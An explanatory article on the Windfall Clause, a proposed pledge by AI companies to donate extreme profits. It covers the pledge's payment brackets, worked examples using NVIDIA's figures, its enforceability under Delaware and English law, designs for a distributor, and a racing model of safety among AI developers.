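# The Windfall Clause: A Pledge to Give Away Extreme AI Profits

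## The problem of extreme AI profits and the size of the pledge

The Windfall Clause is a proposed pledge for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). A company that signs it, called a signatory, agrees in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits it later earns from AI. The money goes to a distributor, which spends it or passes it on. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues developed the proposal at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and published it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). Profits count as a windfall when a firm's annual profit before income tax reaches roughly 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* series puts GWP at $118.35 trillion for 2025, so the threshold is now about $1.18 trillion in annual profit. O'Keefe and colleagues found no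 company in history that had earned so large a share of GWP.

### How one company could come to earn so much

The worry depends on two predictions, one about labour and one about competition. Most earlier machines took over some tasks and made people more useful at others. Whether AI does the same depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily automated work can replace human work. When it is below 1, the two complement each other and wages rise even as automation spreads, but when it is above 1, employers can switch to machines and wages make up a smaller share of income. If AI could do nearly every job better and more cheaply than a person, many people would be unemployable, and the money that used to pay them would go to the owners of the machines.

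That alone would not make any single company enormous, since many competing firms could divide the gains. O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons to expect few winners. An AI system costs a lot to build and little to copy, which favours companies that are already large. Machine learning systems may also carry over what they learn in one field to another, which would give a company with data from many fields an advantage in each. But they also note that skills might transfer poorly between fields, which would produce a separate monopoly in each industry instead of one company dominating them all, and that systems that learn from less data would reduce the advantage of companies that own a lot of it. Economists were far from agreeing on this, and the report treats a windfall as unlikely but not implausible.

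### From Bostrom's book to the 2020 report

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed the institute, had proposed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "common good principle" held that people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) only for the benefit of all humanity. Bostrom wrote that a firm could honour the principle by adopting a "windfall clause". Its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, and everything above that would go to humanity, either in equal shares or by some other universal moral rule. A country could similarly promise that if its output passed, say, 90% of the world's, it would share out the excess.

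In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe recalled that people at the institute had liked the idea for some time but had done little with it because they were unsure whether company directors could legally agree to it. O'Keefe began working on that question as an intern in the summer of 2018, which led to the report. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) condensed the proposal into a short paper for AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

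The report's threshold is close to Bostrom's. A trillion dollars was about 1.4% of average yearly world output between 2008 and 2017, based on the $73.8 trillion figure in the International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). The rates differ far more. Bostrom's version takes every dollar above its threshold, so a company would gain nothing by earning more, while O'Keefe and colleagues' version never takes more than half of an additional dollar.

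### The case for sharing, and for promising early

The report gives four public motives for the pledge, the first of which is lost work. The conference paper suggests that the money could pay for retraining, or for useful activities that markets do not reward, such as community service. Poor countries might need it most, because automation could stop them from growing rich through cheap manufacturing labour. The argument holds even if mass unemployment is unlikely, as long as there is a real chance of it, just as people insure their homes against fire without expecting one.

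The second motive is inequality, which would be a concern even if everyone kept their jobs. Share ownership is concentrated among a few people, and the leading AI firms are in a few countries. An extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one. Extreme wealth also brings political and cultural influence, which may last a long time if one firm stays dominant.

O'Keefe and colleagues also hope the payments will smooth the transition to the new economy. They describe them as a kind of "unemployability insurance" and argue that people who keep their standard of living are less likely to support drastic or violent responses. This is plausible, but people would have to believe the money will reach them, and a company's promise to a distributor that may not yet exist would do little to reassure someone who has just lost a job.

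The last motive concerns norms. Many AI companies have published ethical principles, some of which critics have dismissed as "ethics washing". A binding promise of money would be a firmer test of good intentions, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call it a "convincing, costly signal". This is in some tension with the rest of their case, because much of the pledge's appeal to companies is that it costs them very little when they sign, and a cheap promise is weaker evidence of sincerity than an expensive one.

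The low expected cost also explains why firms are meant to sign early. The conference paper calls the pledge an *ex ante* commitment, meaning one that takes effect before any individual firm has a serious prospect of the windfall. A promise to pay $100 has an expected cost of $1 if the chance of having to pay is 1 in 100, and $50 if it is 1 in 2. A company that expects the windfall therefore has much more to lose by signing, and it will also have more money to fight a tax. Early on, nobody knows which firm will win, so a rule for sharing the profits looks fair from almost every position. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, notes the same advantage but adds that starting early is hard because people do not yet recognise the project as important.

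### The Windfall Function

The formula that fixes how much a signatory owes at each level of profit is the Windfall Function. O’Keefe and colleagues wanted it to meet six aims:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily check whether a signatory has paid what it owes.
- Scale-sensitivity: the bill depends on profits relative to the world economy, since a sum that looks gigantic today may look ordinary after decades of growth.
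- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a difference to the problems that motivate the pledge.
- Pre-windfall commitment: a signatory pays small amounts as it approaches windfall profits. This gives everyone practice while little is at stake, and it leaves evidence that the company regarded itself as bound.
- Incentive alignment: a signatory is always better off earning more.
- Competitiveness: the pledge does not cripple signatories against rivals that never signed.

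The paper's illustrative version of the clause works like a progressive income tax, dividing profits into four brackets and applying a higher rate to each successive one. The table adds the brackets' dollar values at 2025 GWP.

| Profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits within the bracket | Bracket in dollars, at 2025 GWP |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | up to $118 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion |
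| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion |
| above 10% | 50% | above $11.8 trillion |

The 1% rate is about what a typical large American company gives to charity, and the 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate. The top bracket is included mostly for completeness, because a company with a 20% profit margin would need revenue equal to half of gross world product to reach it.

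Take a signatory whose profits equal 2% of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes one hundredth, or 0.009% of GWP, and on the last 1% it owes a fifth, or 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, roughly a tenth of its profits. In general, if *p* is profit as a percentage of GWP, the amount owed, also as a percentage of GWP, is:

- 0, for *p* up to 0.1
- 0.01 × (*p* − 0.1), for *p* between 0.1 and 1
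- 0.009 + 0.2 × (*p* − 1), for *p* between 1 and 10
- 1.809 + 0.5 × (*p* − 10), for *p* above 10

Each line begins at the value where the previous one ends, so the total owed never jumps, even though the rate does. At 2025 GWP, a firm with profits of exactly 1% of GWP owes about $10.7 billion. If it earns another billion, it owes $200 million of it and keeps $800 million, before tax. If passing 1% instead triggered a flat charge of 20% on all profits, the bill would jump from $10.7 billion to $237 billion, and the firm would be better off stopping at $1.18 trillion than earning anything between that and about $1.47 trillion. It would then have a strong reason to waste or hide money, which incentive alignment is meant to prevent.

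In the report's second example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The year is based on AI researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at all economically relevant tasks, and the size of the economy comes from projections by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. Its total for the year is $488.12 billion.

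That result is very sensitive to economic growth. The Windfall Clause acknowledges that GWP could be higher than forecast if the forecasts leave out advanced AI. If AI doubled the economy to $536 trillion, the same $5 trillion would be only 0.93% of GWP, just short of a windfall, and the company would owe about $45 billion, less than a tenth as much. Scale-sensitivity is meant to have this effect, since the firm is less dominant in a richer world. But a technology that greatly increases everyone's output could then produce some very large companies that owe little.

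All the numbers are open to revision. O'Keefe and colleagues consider other thresholds, a rate that rises continuously, and lower rates for firms more likely to win. They also see promise in a version tied to a company's stock market value, which managers cannot easily lower without angering shareholders. However, a firm could then owe money without having made a profit. Other variants use shares or caps on profit.

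### Would the clause ever be triggered?

An obvious objection is that no company will ever earn enough for the pledge to matter. By the report's figures, only the state oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1% of gross world product in 2018. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06% and would have owed nothing.

At least one technology company has since passed the lower threshold. NVIDIA (2026), which designs chips for AI data centres, reported $141.45 billion of profit before tax for the year to January 25, 2026, or 0.12% of 2025 GWP. The year before, it made $84 billion, or about 0.075% of 2024 GWP. Had it signed the pledge, it would have owed about $231 million for the year to January 2026. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported almost as much profit, $141.41 billion, for the following six months alone. Its profits over the four quarters to July 26, 2026 total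 $229.7 billion, or 0.19% of 2025 GWP, on which it would owe about $1.1 billion.

These are small sums for such a company. A firm that earns 0.2% of GWP owes 0.001% of GWP, or 0.5% of its profits. NVIDIA would have to earn about five times as much to reach the 20% bracket. Around $30 billion of its four-quarter profit came from gains on shares in other companies. A contract that defines profit as income before tax would count those gains, including any on shares NVIDIA has not sold.

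The model developers OpenAI and Anthropic would have owed nothing for 2025, since neither had close to $118 billion in revenue, let alone profit. A pledge limited to model developers would so far have missed the large profits of one of their main chip suppliers. The report's definition of a firm covers those that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, and it is unclear whether a chip seller fits it.

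The contract would also need to specify which measure of GWP to use and which body's figures to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues expect little trouble over the true size of GWP, and they are right at market exchange rates, where the IMF's 2025 figure of $118.2 trillion is within 0.2% of the World Bank's. But the IMF also publishes a total of $210.3 trillion, which adjusts for price differences between countries. Using that total would reduce NVIDIA's bill from $1.1 billion to about $0.2 billion.

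O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection by saying that the clause is meant for a narrow set of futures, that AI makes such profits possible, and that later versions could adjust the thresholds. They add that some benefits, such as calmer public attitudes to AI, could arrive even if no payment is ever due. This last reply is the weakest, and it is in tension with a footnote elsewhere in the report, where they grant that the clause would help with economic turbulence only if it is triggered.

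The objection is harder to answer when many companies share the wealth from AI. Suppose ten signatories each earned 0.9% of GWP. Together they would earn 9% of GWP and owe 0.08% of GWP, about $95 billion at 2025 levels. A single signatory earning the same 9% would owe 1.609%, or $1.9 trillion, twenty times as much. Workers who lost their jobs to AI would be no better off in the first case, yet the pledge would do very little for them. The pledge addresses profits concentrated in a single company, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that other policies must deal with the harms of AI when no firm earns a windfall.

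The report argues only that the Windfall Clause is promising enough to deserve more work. Its authors "are not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted". Asked in the Future of Life Institute interview why the world needs a Windfall Clause, O'Keefe would not say that it does, and called the clause one mechanism that might solve some of the problems.

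## Whether a company may sign, and whether it can be made to pay

Directors manage other people's money, so it is not obvious that they may promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars of it. O'Keefe and colleagues examined the question mainly under the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. They concluded that directors may sign the clause and that courts would enforce it, though the first conclusion is better supported than the second.

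### What Delaware lets directors promise

Delaware companies may give to charity, but a gift must serve the company's interests. Courts usually leave that judgment to directors under the business judgment rule, which protects a decision if the directors had no personal stake in it, informed themselves properly and rationally believed it was good for the company. The benefit can be as vague as goodwill. Without the rule, directors would fear a lawsuit over every failure and avoid risks worth taking.

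Gifts must also be "reasonable", and Delaware courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a guide. The main case is *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990), in which shareholders of Occidental Petroleum challenged a gift to build a museum for the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. Estimates of the gift ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income. The court found it reasonable without deciding which figure was right, and Delaware's Supreme Court agreed. The case is weak support for gifts above 10%, because the court was approving a settlement and avoided the question of size. Still, O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a corporate gift, though at least two of the few they list were friendly suits, in which both sides wanted the gift to stand.

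Measured against the 10% guide, the illustrative pledge is less extreme than it sounds. The amount owed stays below 10% of profits until profits reach about 1.9% of GWP, and it passes 17% only at about 6.4% of GWP. The company in the example, which earns $5 trillion and owes $488.12 billion, pays 9.8% of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues do not make this comparison. They argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, not by what it ends up costing.

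*The Windfall Clause* compares the pledge to stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options to buy shares at six cents each. He used them in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares, for a gain of more than $5.3 billion before tax. Investors had valued the whole company at $100 million in 2005, so the pay looks absurd in hindsight, but it was probably appropriate when Facebook granted it. The analogy supports judging the pledge by what was known when the company signed it. It is weaker on what the company gets in return, since options reward an executive for raising the share price, while the pledge has to justify its cost through goodwill, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation. A closer precedent, cited in an endnote, is *Tyson Foods* (2007), in which a Delaware court considered benefits that a company had promised to a consultant's wife. The court held that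 the relevant cost was the risk the company took on when it signed, regardless of what it later paid.

### How cheap the promise really is

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that in 2019 the pledge's expected cost was $649 million for a firm with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion example by 2060, after which it would owe $488.12 billion a year forever. They discounted future payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software firms. The estimate is about 60% more than the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year.

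The sum contains a slip. The usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year of delay, but the report multiplies by 0.9, which shrinks distant payments too quickly. With the usual method, the expected cost today is:

chance of a windfall × yearly payment × 11 ÷ 1.1ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of years until the first payment, and 11 is the value, at the date of that payment, of a dollar a year forever, including the first dollar. Only the first line below is a figure published in the report. The other two are recalculations.

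- 1% chance, first payment after 41 years, multiplying by 0.9: $649 million
- 1% chance, first payment after 41 years, dividing by 1.1: $1.08 billion
- 10% chance, first payment after 10 years, dividing by 1.1: $207 billion

The correction alone barely weakens the argument, since a large company can afford $1.08 billion. But in the last line, the better odds raise the cost tenfold and the shorter wait raises it another nineteenfold. Even in 2010 dollars, before adjusting for inflation, that is nearly as much as NVIDIA's pre-tax profit for the four quarters to July 2026.

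A board facing that figure could not defend the pledge as cheap. It would need to believe rationally that goodwill, recruitment and political protection were worth about $200 billion to the company. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm that earned a windfall without having signed might face heavy taxes or expropriation anyway, so the pledge could replace a cost instead of adding one. That works only if governments refrain from such measures in return, and a private contract cannot oblige them to. The low-cost argument therefore suits a firm with a remote chance of a windfall, and is weakest for the leading developers, whose signatures matter most. A company that tells investors it will transform the economy within a decade will also struggle to convince a judge that extreme profits are unlikely.

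### Public benefit corporations and tax deductions

Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom to sign such a pledge than an ordinary company. Both run their businesses through public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, so that it benefits humanity over the long term. An ordinary board has to show that a gift helps the company, but Anthropic's could also count the good the money would do, which would matter most when the pledge is expensive.

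The form permits such a choice without requiring it. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone but stockholders. OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty to put the mission ahead of shareholders, but only in decisions about safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the company's plans. A promise to share profits is hard to describe as a safety or security decision. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) also secured a commitment that OpenAI's nonprofit would keep control of the business and appoint its board, so the nonprofit could choose directors who favour a pledge.

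These arrangements may not last. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) guarantees the nonprofit's control only while the nonprofit holds a special class of shares. Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can end the trust that oversees its mission. This is another reason to sign early, because a contract made by a sympathetic board also binds later boards.

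A change in US tax law has made corporate giving slightly more expensive. For tax years beginning after 2025, American companies can deduct charitable gifts only to the extent that they exceed 1% of taxable income (Quesenberry and Tucker, 2025, *Navigating the New 1 Percent Floor On Corporate Charitable Deductions*). A signatory with profits below 1% of GWP always owes less than 1% of those profits, so it would get no deduction for its payments unless other gifts lifted its total above the floor. The 10% ceiling on deductions, which courts use as a guide to whether a gift is reasonable, has not changed.

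In the $5 trillion example, the first $50 billion of gifts would earn no deduction. If all the profit were taxable in the United States at the 21% federal rate, losing that deduction would add $10.5 billion to the company's yearly tax bill. Under the rules set out in Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025), the company could not carry the lost deduction into a later year, because its gifts would be below the ceiling. Bloomberg Government's *New Corporate Charitable Donation Rule Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) advises companies to check whether payments they used to call gifts qualify as business expenses instead. A signatory might try this, since its directors would already be arguing that the pledge was good for business, but no court has considered whether a windfall payment qualifies.

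O'Keefe and colleagues found promising evidence that Chinese firms could sign, but stressed that none of them was an expert in Chinese law. The version of China's company law they consulted required companies to "bear social responsibilities", and its charity law let companies deduct gifts of up to 12% of profits.

### Why the promise would bind

A contract normally needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something. A distributor could meet this requirement by agreeing to set up charitable programmes and publicise the company's giving. If it gave nothing, American courts could still enforce the company's promise through promissory estoppel, a doctrine that protects people who reasonably rely on a promise. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a promised donation to charity would be enforceable without proof that anyone relied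 on it. California and New York still require that proof, which a distributor could supply by hiring staff and preparing to receive the money.

Shareholders who object to the pledge would generally have three years from the signing to sue in Delaware for breach of the directors' duties. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract from 1986 and argued that each payment was a new wrong. The court held that any wrong had occurred when the company took on the obligation. By that reasoning, a shareholder who waited until 2060 to challenge a pledge signed in 2026 would be 31 years too late. The time limit offers much less protection to a company that signs a year or two before its windfall.

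Even a timely and well-founded challenge might not stop the payments. Before blocking a contract, a Delaware judge weighs the harm to outsiders who made it in good faith. When shareholders of the pipeline company El Paso challenged its merger with Kinder Morgan, the judge thought they would probably prove their case but refused to rewrite the deal, because Kinder Morgan had never agreed to the new terms. In *Revlon*, the court did override a bidder's contractual rights, but it seems to have regarded that bidder as a participant in the wrongdoing, so a distributor should stay independent of the signatory's managers. Both cases concern mergers, and a judge might be less protective of a charity that had given little in return for hundreds of billions of dollars.

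### Three ways around the pledge

A company that cannot cancel the pledge might try to avoid triggering it, most simply by booking the profits in a subsidiary or sister company that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of everything it controls, wherever they are earned. This loophole is fairly easy to close because parent companies already combine their majority-owned subsidiaries' earnings with their own in their accounts.

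A company could also try to avoid paying the distributor by first paying the money to shareholders. Delaware companies normally pay dividends out of surplus, which is what remains after subtracting their debts. A binding pledge is a debt, so it reduces the surplus. Under a rarely used exception, a company without a surplus can pay "nimble dividends" out of recent profits. The contract would need to give the distributor's claim priority over these dividends.

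Selling the AI itself to a buyer that has not signed is harder to prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count as profit, so the pledge would take its share. Suppose the technology is worth $9 trillion, of which the pledge would take $6 trillion and leave shareholders $3 trillion. Shareholders would gain from any offer above $3 trillion if the sale were exempt, but if the pledge takes its share, they would lose by accepting less than the full $9 trillion.

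This assumes that the price reflects what the technology is worth. If insiders expect a business unit to earn a windfall but everyone else values it at $100 billion, the company could sell the unit for shares in the buyer and give those shares to its own shareholders. At 2025 GWP, a $100 billion profit is below the lowest threshold, so the company would owe nothing, and its shareholders would still own the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have closed every loophole, and they expect later work to draft and test better versions.

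### The search for a loophole

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that good drafting may not be enough. If a company earned $11 trillion in a year and owed $10 trillion of it under the pledge, it could rationally spend almost $10 trillion on getting out. The contract's drafters must work long before the windfall, on a tiny budget. Even if they had $10 million, which would be generous, the company could spend about a million times as much.

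Leike looked for precedents and found no close match. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent several million dollars suing two campaigners who had handed out critical leaflets. The campaigners represented themselves and spent about £30,000, so the ratio of spending was still below a thousand to one. They lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the imbalance had made their trial unfair.

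Leike's figures fit Bostrom's version of the clause, which takes everything above a trillion dollars. Under the illustrative brackets, a company earning $11 trillion at 2025 GWP would owe about $2 trillion, so the ratio falls to about 200,000 to one for a single year. This barely weakens the objection, especially since a company that escaped the clause would save money in every later year too.

One reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, the outcome depends on the facts and the judge, and another billion dollars makes little difference. This is persuasive for a trial, but less so for lobbying for a new law or for a search for weaknesses that begins years before anyone sues. The comparison also sets a drafting budget against a litigation budget, but by the time of a lawsuit the distributor would have a claim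 worth trillions, and governments that expected to benefit might help fund the case.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees. O'Keefe has also proposed borrowing protections from loan agreements, such as rules on accounting and on where the company is based, but thinks the best option is to turn the right to payment into a tradable security. Investors who bought these securities would have their own reasons to sue. But money paid to them would not go to the public, so the distributor could sell only part of its claim without defeating the purpose of the pledge.

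### When breaking the promise pays

English law matters because Google DeepMind is an English company and because businesses around the world choose English law for their contracts. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of an unfinished series on the pledge in seven jurisdictions, raises no objection to signing. English judges overrule directors only for bad faith or a decision that no reasonable director could have made. The paper's main concern is what a court would do after a breach.

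The usual remedy is damages, which aim to put the injured side where it would have been if the other had kept its word. When the loss depends on events that never happened, an English court estimates the chances, but it awards nothing for "remote speculation". Suppose a signatory sells its most promising AI system before earning any windfall. The distributor would have to persuade a judge that this system would have earned more than 1% of GWP. The low chance of a windfall makes the pledge cheap to sign, but it also makes the pledge hard to value in court. This difficulty largely disappears once windfall profits appear in the company's accounts, since the distributor can then sue for a definite sum.

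The alternative is specific performance, an order to do what the contract requires. Judges can refuse it, and they usually do if money would be adequate compensation. A company that promised to pay money has an obvious argument that it would be. Judges will not grant specific performance if the promise was a pure gift, or if the order would force the company to break a contract with an innocent buyer. They may therefore be unable to order it against a company that has already sold the AI in good faith.

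Weak remedies create an opportunity for what economists call efficient breach, in which a party breaks a contract because that costs less than keeping it. Let *D* be the debt, *p* the chance that a court makes the company pay in full, and *C* the legal and reputational cost of the fight. Keeping the promise costs *D*. Breaking it costs *C* plus, on average, *pD*. Breach is therefore cheaper whenever:

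*C* < (1 − *p*) × *D*

If a company owes $488 billion and has a 90% chance of being made to pay, breaching the contract is cheaper than honoring it unless the legal fight costs at least $48.8 billion. Even if the company is certain to lose, delaying payment by three years cuts its present cost by a quarter at a 10% discount rate, so the contract should charge interest. This comparison leaves out any moral objection directors may have to a breach, but it shows that enforcement must be almost certain when the debt is this large. Even at a 99% chance of payment, the fight would have to cost $4.9 billion to cancel out the expected savings from a breach.

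Several repairs could raise *p*, though each has a weakness:

| Repair | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Experts, instead of a judge, value the distributor's loss | The company would press for sceptics on the panel, and it knows its own prospects better than they do |
| Both sides agree in the contract that a windfall is not "remote speculation" | A court might strike this out as a penalty, because it could lead to enormous damages |
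| The distributor gives something in return for the promise | This makes specific performance possible, but a judge may still prefer damages |
| The contract names specific performance as the main remedy | English judges resist attempts to limit their discretion |
| The company promises a unique class of shares instead of cash | Creating and issuing them may require the support of 75% of shareholders' votes |
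| The company must give notice before selling or licensing its AI | It may sell a valuable system without realising what it is, or simply ignore the rule |

*England & Wales & Windfalls* also recommends an explicit duty of good faith, but warns that English courts often read such duties narrowly and suggests that companies look for a more favourable legal system. That may solve the good-faith problem but would help less with damages, because other common-law countries calculate them in much the same way. Giving something in return and charging interest are easy and worth doing in any case. Advance notice looks the most useful of the remaining measures, since it gives the distributor a chance to stop a sale before an innocent buyer acquires rights.

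These repairs all depend on courts that can enforce their judgments. A company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, or use its own AI to win in court. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, giving the distributor a stake in the company, and entitling the distributor to use any AI that would give the company an advantage in litigation. The stake is the most robust of these, because the distributor would hold it before any dispute began. Access to the AI would depend on the company keeping another promise during a lawsuit, when it would gain most from breaking it.

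## Who receives the money, and the effect on competition between developers

Even if courts enforce the pledge perfectly, it only moves money from a company to a distributor. How much good the money does depends on who runs the distributor and what they may spend it on. These choices also affect how hard AI developers race each other, because a company has less to fear from losing if it expects to like what its rival's donations fund.

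### Three designs for a distributor

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a distributor to spend funds effectively, be accountable enough that powerful people cannot divert the money, and be legitimate in the eyes of the people it serves. It also has to appeal to firms, or none will sign the clause. They sketched three designs for a distributor without choosing between them.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grant-making body run by experts in fields such as public health, economics and psychology, who would fund only highly cost-effective projects. It is the strongest design on effectiveness but the weakest on legitimacy, because nobody elects the experts and people outside the poorest countries, where most of the best projects are, might resent getting nothing. Guaranteeing every country a set amount would help but would make the fund less effective. To prevent corruption, several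 managers from different countries would have to approve each grant, and none could approve one that mainly benefits their own country. Usually only a state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing funds, and attorneys general have little incentive to do so. The fund's charter would therefore give outsiders a contractual right to monitor the managers and sue them, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues took from a law review article by Geoffrey Manne.

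Under the Windfall Trust design, every living person, or perhaps every adult, would be an equal beneficiary. The trustees could pay the money out or invest it for later generations, and beneficiaries could hold them to the legal duties of trustees. The money could go to several trusts in different countries, so signatories could stop paying one that a government had seized. Equal shares are easy to defend but spread the money thinly. The $488 billion a year in the report's example, divided among ten billion people, is about $49 each, which would help someone very poor but make little difference to most people in rich countries. O'Keefe and colleagues also left open whether a trust for all of humanity could legally count as a charity.

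The AI for Good Fund would pay teams, called pods, to apply AI to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending poverty and hunger. Each pod would cover a field such as health or infrastructure, and an oversight body would expand, merge or close pods according to their results. The fund's legitimacy would come from goals that governments have already agreed on, and from a board that might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives. The oversight body could pay only pods, which limits what a corrupt board could do. But the pods' work must involve AI or its effects, even where something cheaper would do more good. The pods would also need AI systems, possibly the signatory's own. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a signatory count free services towards its debt if a pod asked for them.

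### The organisation called the Windfall Trust

The trust for everyone is the design people have since tried to develop. The Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that would belong to all of humanity and eventually give everyone a minimum income. Payments would start with the most economically vulnerable, which makes better use of a small sum than equal shares would. In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. An early outline, Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, lists the legal forms the project's founders wanted to study, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, a perpetual Islamic trust.

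Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher at the organisation, argues for a global dividend (Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*). Alaska already pays each resident roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year from oil revenue, though the state can cut the payment when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. Yelizarova cites Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse as a warning. The government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, but most people needed cash and sold them cheaply to brokers, which helped create the oligarchs. She concludes that people must understand and trust a dividend scheme before there is money in it. She also considers the original Windfall Clause "likely insufficient for today's landscape", because companies can shift, hide or reinvest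 their profits.

Windfall Trust now works mainly on preparing governments. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* promises tools for assessing economic risks and designing responses. CSIS, a Washington think tank, introduces the organisation as a "policy accelerator" in its podcast episode *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*. In July 2026, Windfall Trust brought 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other groups to Washington to plan for two different AI futures, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announces 14 grants totalling $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. Windfall Trust will use one of the grants to expand a network of working groups on economic policy in North America, Europe and Latin America.

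None of these projects creates a fund that a signatory could pay. If the organisation became a distributor, the OpenAI grant would be awkward, because a distributor must be willing to sue the companies that owe it money.

### Why a company would sign, and why investors might object

O'Keefe and colleagues give firms three selfish reasons to sign. First, the pledge could win goodwill from customers. Second, it could help with recruitment, since many AI researchers seem to prefer socially responsible employers. The paper cites a study which found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, although other differences between the firms may explain part of the gap. Third, the pledge could make governments less likely to impose harsh taxes or seize the company. A foreign government would already expect a share of the money for its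 people, and if it nationalised the firm, it would anger every other country expecting a share. These benefits start when the company signs, while the large payments come much later, if at all.

There is a discouraging precedent for giving money away to avoid expropriation. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made enormous profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, to be spent on social welfare. The governor refused it because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the company's profits.

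Signing could also draw unwelcome attention if politicians take it as a sign that the company expects to dominate the economy. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that directors should avoid expensive promises, so a company that signs probably thinks it is unlikely to earn a windfall.

A more serious worry is that investors will prefer companies that have not signed. At profits of 2% of GWP, the illustrative brackets take about a tenth of what the owners would otherwise receive before tax. That matters a lot to investors who buy the shares for the chance of such profits, though hardly at all to those who think such profits nearly impossible. Capital could then move to less public-spirited developers, making them more likely to win. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern, suggest paying in shares instead of cash, and accept that the project may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates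 perverse incentives. They are less worried that the pledge would discourage innovation, partly because developers do not bear all the harm their inventions cause, so a weaker incentive to build them could be an improvement.

### A model of the race

That last point suggests the pledge could also make AI development safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, tested the idea by adding a pledge to a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that model, firms race to build AI that would transform society, and they can go faster by taking less care:

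1. Each firm has a capability *c*, drawn at random between zero and a maximum. It measures how fast the firm could go if it ignored safety.
2. Each firm chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
3. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*. Disaster is worth 0 to everyone.
4. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *e*. Here *e* is "enmity", which measures how bad a rival's win is compared with disaster. At 0 a firm does not mind who wins, and at 1 it would as soon have a disaster.

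Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while accepting defeat is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up does better by overtaking whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or chooses full safety if its lead is at least *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%.

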